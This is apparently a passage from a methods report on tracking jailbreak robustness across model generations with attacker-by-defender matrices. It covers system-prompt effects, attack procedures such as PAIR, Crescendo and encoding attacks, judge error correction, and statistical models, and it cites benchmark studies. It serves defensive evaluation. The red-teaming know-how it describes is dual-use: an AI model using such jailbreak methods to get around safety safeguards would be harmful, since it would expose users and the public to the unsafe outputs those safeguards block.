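The system prompt can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made jailbreak prompts for seven open-weight models in their default state, then replayed them after giving each model a system prompt that described a personality, such as a conscientious or an extraverted one. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2 to 58 percent, while another's against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54 percent to as low as 2 percent. In matrix one, which is made up, two years of better defenses cut the 2026 attackers' success rate by 49 percentage points, so a different system prompt could hide the entire gain.

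Those are the extremes among 105 combinations of model, attack and personality, and the models are small and fairly old. But the effect doesn't seem limited to personality prompts. In a further test, 15 role prompts like those users share changed a default rate of 14 percent by −10 to +50 percentage points. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of the personality prompts, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the problem. Testers should use the original system prompt if they have it, and also try a few other common ones to see whether the defenders' ranking stays the same.

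Testers who rely on a hosting service may lose access to some of the models they planned to test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, lost two of the ten models it had chosen for a jailbreak test because a hosting service changed its offering shortly after the selection (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*).

### Saving the attackers

For each date, testers need both attack strings and attacker procedures, with several settings for each procedure. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found, for two families of attack, that the best single configuration failed on some harmful requests where other configurations succeeded. The settings should also come from the attacker's date. MLCommons chose the attack settings that worked best on three development models. That is sensible for a benchmark of current systems,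 but tuning a 2024 procedure on a 2026 model would give the attacker knowledge that was not available in 2024.

Attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defender. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues report that ordinary language models refuse about 85 percent of requests to write attacks. They trained an attacker to refuse less, but it still refused three times in 15 conversations, always when attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro. In longer trial runs, it gradually stopped attacking and began thanking the target for its insights. A simple success rate would count all these failures as successful defenses. The study ran only one conversation for each request and target, so it can't rank the models, but it gives a good reason to log attacker failures separately. If newer attacker models refuse more often, they could look weaker than older ones.

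Testers should withhold some of each date's procedures from developers until the final run, since a developer may have trained on any prompt it has seen. MLCommons withholds its attacks for this reason, although the harmful requests used in them come from a public practice set.

### Filling the cells

Every cell should use the same harmful tasks, the same attack budget and the same judge. Testers should choose the tasks without looking at how models from any one date respond. MLCommons picked requests that most of its 12 screening models handled safely but at least two answered unsafely. If all the screening models in a time-shift test dated from 2026, this method would favor requests that 2026 models tend to refuse, and older models might look worse than they should.

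Testers should run each attack procedure in two ways. In the replay test, they take the prompts that the procedure found against a defender from its own date and send them to every defender. In the adaptive test, they run the procedure from scratch against each defender. When the replay test sends prompts back to the defender they were found against, testers should collect new answers, because reusing the answers that were used to choose the prompts would inflate the result.

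For example, a team might take ten procedures from each of three dates and run each against three defenders, on 20 tasks, with three random seeds. That makes 5,400 adaptive searches, or at most 540,000 queries if each search is limited to 100. A small pilot would help the team choose the limit, because progress is hard to measure in cells close to 0 or 100 percent. The team should also run the cells in random order over the same few days. Otherwise, a provider's unannounced update could coincide with the switch from one year's attackers to the next.

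Finally, each defender should face harmless requests that look suspicious, to measure over-refusal, and ordinary tasks, to measure answer quality. Some of the harmless requests should use the same wrapping as the jailbreaks. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when testers asked plainly. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave harmful answers that the judge couldn't decode. Wrapped harmless requests would help explain such results, because a model that refuses one is probably reacting to the wrapping, while a model that gives an irrelevant answer probably didn't understand it.

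### A model of the matrix

Let p_ij be the chance that an attacker from date i succeeds against a defender from date j. A suitable model is:

logit(p_ij) = μ + a_i − d_j + g_ij

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. μ is the average level, a_i is the attacker's strength and d_j is the defender's strength. The interaction g_ij is how much better or worse the attacker does against this particular defender than the overall strengths of the two predict. By convention, the a's and the d's each average zero, as do the g's in every row and column.

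In matrix one, replacing the 2024 defender with the 2026 defender divides the odds of a successful attack by nine for both the 2024 and the 2026 attackers, so the two changes are equal on the logit scale. Percentages would be misleading here, because the success rate falls by 25 points for the 2024 attackers and 49 points for the 2026 attackers, which makes it look as if the defenses improved more against newer attacks.

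The model also shows exactly why contemporary pairings can't measure progress. On the diagonal, the attacker and defender share a date, t:

logit(p_tt) = μ + a_t − d_t + g_tt

Adding any amount c_t to both a_t and d_t doesn't change the diagonal cells, where the attackers and defender are from the same year. In any other cell, with attackers from year i and the defender from year j, it changes the logit by c_i − c_j, which is generally not zero. If every cell starts at 30 percent and c is −1.1 for 2024, 0 for 2025 and 1.1 for 2026, the result is matrix one. The diagonal stays at 30 percent, but the logit for 2026 attackers against the 2024 defender rises by 2.2, which raises their success rate to 79 percent.

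The model has no separate term for time shift. A steady effect of time shift, γ(i − j), is the same as γi − γj, so no data could separate it from steady gains by attackers and defenders. Common and colleagues compared "past", "present" and "future" phages directly and treated the dates of the phages and bacteria as random effects. Their method is a good way to test whether time shift matters, while the model here is better for estimating how much each side gained.

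### Fitting the two examples

These are the fitted values, in logits, for the two made-up matrices. In matrix two, the developer alternately blocks two kinds of attack.

| | Matrix one | Matrix two |
|---|---|---|
| Average level, μ | −0.85 | −1.36 |
| Attacker strength in 2024, 2025, 2026 | −1.10, 0, 1.10 | 0.13, −0.25, 0.13 |
| Defender strength in 2024, 2025, 2026 | −1.10, 0, 1.10 | −0.13, 0.25, −0.13 |
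| Share of variation due to interactions | 0% | 80% |

In matrix one, each side gains 1.1 logits a year, because each year of progress multiplied or divided the odds by three and the natural logarithm of three is 1.1. The interactions are all zero apart from rounding.

In matrix two, the 2025 defender is slightly stronger on average, but the 2026 defender is no stronger than the 2024 one, so there is no trend. Most of the pattern is in the interactions:

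| | 2024 defender | 2025 defender | 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attackers | 0.25 | −0.51 | 0.25 |
| 2025 attackers | −0.51 | 1.02 | −0.51 |
| 2026 attackers | 0.25 | −0.51 | 0.25 |

The 1.02 in the middle means the 2025 attackers' odds of success against the 2025 defender are about 2.8 times the odds predicted from overall strengths. The defender happened to be weak against that year's attack methods.

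With three dates on each side, the model has nine free parameters for nine cells, so it fits any matrix perfectly. Testers therefore need repeats within each cell to distinguish real interactions from noise. One check is to estimate the interactions from half of the attack procedures and see whether they improve predictions for the other half.

Real matrices are also less tidy. Common and colleagues' full results, as percentages of bacteria infected, were:

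| | Day 1 bacteria | Day 4 bacteria | Day 9 bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 phages | 98 | 17 | 0 |
| Day 4 phages | 90 | 74 | 1 |
| Day 9 phages | 85 | 79 | 36 |

The diagonal falls from 98 to 36 percent, so the bacteria were winning. But the phages were improving too, since their success against the day 9 bacteria rose from 0 to 36 percent. The first column doesn't show this improvement because almost every phage could infect the day 1 bacteria. The fall from 98 to 85 percent in that column is weak evidence that the phages had lost some of their old abilities, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

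The 0 percent cell is a technical problem because its logit is minus infinity. A Bayesian model with weak prior assumptions would give it a large negative but finite value. Testers should report how much their estimates depend on those assumptions.

### What counts as a replicate

Common and colleagues tested about 10,000 pairs of phages and bacteria, but these came from only eight separately evolving populations. They calculated confidence intervals from the variation among the eight populations, because phages from the same population share most of their history.

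Attack strings have histories too. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak template are a single lineage, meaning a family of attacks with a common origin. The model can allow for this by adding random effects for the harmful task, k, and the attacker lineage, l:

logit(p_ijkl) = μ + a_i − d_j + g_ij + u_k + v_l

u_k is how easy task k is to get through, and v_l is how strong lineage l is compared with others from its date. A fuller version would let each lineage's strength vary between defenders. Otherwise, one attack that happened to work very well on one model could look like an interaction between two whole generations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for fitting hierarchical models like this to AI evaluations.

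Ignoring lineages can make the results look far more certain than they are. If a cell contains n attempts, with m from each lineage, and attempts from the same lineage have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent attempts:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The example plan has 600 adaptive searches in each cell, 60 from each of ten procedures. If each procedure is its own lineage and ρ is 0.1, the 600 searches provide about as much information as 87 independent ones. Doubling the number of random seeds would raise this only to 93, but doubling the number of procedures would raise it to 174. Testers should therefore spend most of any extra budget on finding more kinds of attack.

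The right replicate depends on the claim. Repeated answers measure how reliably one prompt works on one model, while repeated searches measure how reliably a procedure finds such prompts. Claims about the attackers of 2026 require several independent lineages from that year, and claims about its defenses require models from several developers. With one model per date, d_j describes only that model. Chang and colleagues found that even retraining on the same data can noticeably change a model's vulnerability.

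### Noisy answers and noisy verdicts

A model may answer a harmful request once and refuse it the next time, and a judge may change its verdict on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured both kinds of variation with four attacks, five models and two judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for the attack program PAIR fell from 96 to 80 percent.

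Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five harmful verdicts before counting an attack as successful, but this is a poor way to measure change over time. If a judge flags a harmful answer 95 percent of the time, the answer has only a 60 percent chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter rule therefore lowers an attack's measured success rate when the judge's verdicts vary. With the judge's temperature at zero, its verdicts never varied, so requiring ten made no difference. With the temperature at 1, requiring ten gave an attack called Crescendo a success rate of 32 percent instead of 86 percent. Averaging the verdicts would avoid this problem.

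Success rates also depended on the random seed used to generate the attack. They usually varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds, and in one setup by 50. A larger test would probably show less variation, because this one used only ten harmful prompts, so each prompt changed the success rate by ten points. Still, the recommended minimum of three seeds seems sensible.

Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and calculated both the average harmfulness score and the highest one. The average is better for tracking progress, because the highest score soon reaches the top of the scale.

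### When the judge drifts

The same judge can apply different standards in different cells. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with human policy as the cases it grades change. In a time-shift test, newer models may write in a style that the judge handles badly, and newer attacks may produce stranger answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under several attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance (50 percent) on average. One judge correctly judged 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58 percent of the larger Gemma model's. Readers could easily mistake such a difference in judge accuracy for a difference in safety between the models.

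The judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers. The study included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22 percent. (The text attaches this percentage to the harmless answers, but the counts fit its description of the scores.)

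Repeating a biased judgment doesn't make it more accurate. In Monteuuis and colleagues' tests, attacks ranked in the same order no matter how many harmful verdicts the researchers required. But in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after accounting for false alarms. That attack tries many variations of a prompt, so it has many chances to produce a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem either, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous in a wrong verdict.

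Disagreement between judges over the type of refusal matters less than disagreement over whether a jailbreak succeeded. In *ADVERSA*, any two of the three judges gave the same score on a five-point scale only 41 to 60 percent of the time. But they mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and all three agreed on the four successful jailbreaks.

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate:

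measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In their example, two equally vulnerable systems score 46 and 60 percent. The judge's true positive and false positive rates are 76 and 16 percent on the first system, and 90 and 30 percent on the second. Correcting for these rates gives 50 percent for both systems.

However, the error rates must be measured on the same kinds of answers as the results. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers in its calibration set and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. If those rates had applied to the benchmark, about 38 percent of even a perfectly safe model's answers would have been flagged. Yet the average measured rates were 11 percent for plain requests and 19 percent under attack, both of which the formula would turn into negative success rates. The calibration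 answers were probably much harder to judge than the benchmark's, which may have included many plain refusals.

Human reviewers should label a random sample of answers from every cell, including some the judge rated safe, without knowing the date of the attacker or defender. Maple and colleagues found that human labels seemed to vary more with the model that produced the answers than with the person labeling them, which is another reason to sample every defender. Most of their 859 calibration answers had only one human label, although nine reviewers had agreed well on a first batch of 40.

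Testers should also include uncertainty about the judge in their final estimates. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for assessing the judge and answering the main research question at the same time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers corrections for judge error that also apply to confidence intervals, and warns against the common practice of analyzing raw judge scores.

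Saving every answer also helps, because a better judge can later score the old and new answers together. This is safer than comparing its scores on the new answers with an earlier judge's scores on the old ones. *PromptOps* notes that changing a judge's instructions to fix known mistakes can cause new mistakes on cases the judge used to handle well.

### More capable harmful answers

A newer model may refuse more often but give more useful answers when a jailbreak works. Suppose a 2024 model complies with 30 percent of attacks, and 40 percent of those answers would help a criminal. A 2026 model complies with 20 percent, but 90 percent of those answers would help. Compliance has fallen by a third, while the share of attacks that produce helpful answers has risen from 12 to 18 percent.

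Judges differ on which of these they measure. Human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. The StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues used, also scores how helpful the answer is. An incompetent answer from an old model could therefore count as a successful attack in one study and a failed attack in the other.

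Testers should score separately how far an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and how far it gives information that helps someone do it. The standard behind the MLCommons benchmark scores each from 0 to 2, and in most categories a 2 on either makes the answer a violation. The separate scores are less reliable than the final verdict (human agreement was 0.54 and 0.63, compared with 0.88), but without them testers couldn't tell whether answers had become more dangerous.

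Capability can also affect whether an attack works at all. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and a weak model may fail to decode it. Maple and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low success rates of encoding attacks. An old model could seem safer than its successor only because it was less capable. To check, testers could send both models harmless requests in the same code. With open-weight models, they could also compare each model's answers with those of a copy modified not to refuse.

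### Keeping versions comparable

The MLCommons benchmark is a useful guide to controlling the rest of the test. MLCommons sends each of 264 harmful requests to a model both plainly and as jailbreaks, with the same generation settings. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the two rates of safe answers. MLCommons uses the same evaluator throughout and records the model versions, settings and dates.

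MLCommons also tries to exclude any model that helped make the attacks or judge the answers. But after the test, the team discovered that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and that the same model had been tested under a slightly different name. That could make the model look weaker than it is. In a time-shift test, such an overlap would affect some cells more than others, so testers should check the models' underlying weights as well as their names.

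Even with careful controls, results from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable. The average resilience gap was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.6 in version 1.0. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and evaluators, and Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the smaller gap that defenses got much better. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points. To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run both sets of attacks on both sets of models and score all the answers with one evaluator.

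### Reading the matrix

Each pattern in a finished matrix has at least one alternative explanation that testers should rule out. Attackers are in rows and defenders in columns.

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls along every row and rises down every column | Both sides made lasting gains, as in an arms race | The dates cover only one stretch of a slow cycle |
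| Success falls along every row but is flat down the columns | Defenders improved and attackers didn't | The newer attackers' own models often refused to write attacks |
| Success rises down every column but is flat along the rows | Attackers improved and defenders didn't | Newer attackers had a larger budget, or could adapt while older ones only replayed prompts |
| Success falls along the early rows only | Developers blocked old attacks but made no progress against newer ones | The newer attackers succeed so often that differences between defenders don't show |
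| Success falls along a row and then rises | A newer defender lost resistance that an older one had | The newer defender ran with a different system prompt or without its filters, or the judge made more errors on its answers |
| The diagonal is higher than the other cells | Attacks work best on the defenders they were made for, possibly because of a cycle | Testers scored the diagonal on the same answers they used to choose the prompts |
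| Replayed prompts fail on newer defenders but adaptive attacks still work | Developers blocked the wordings and left the weakness | The prompts were lucky finds that would also fail on a second try against the original defender |
| Compliance falls but harmful answers become more useful | Models refuse more, but a successful jailbreak is more dangerous | The judge mistakes longer or more fluent answers for useful ones |
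| All cells are about the same | Neither side changed | Success is close to 0 or 100 percent everywhere, or the dates are a full cycle apart |
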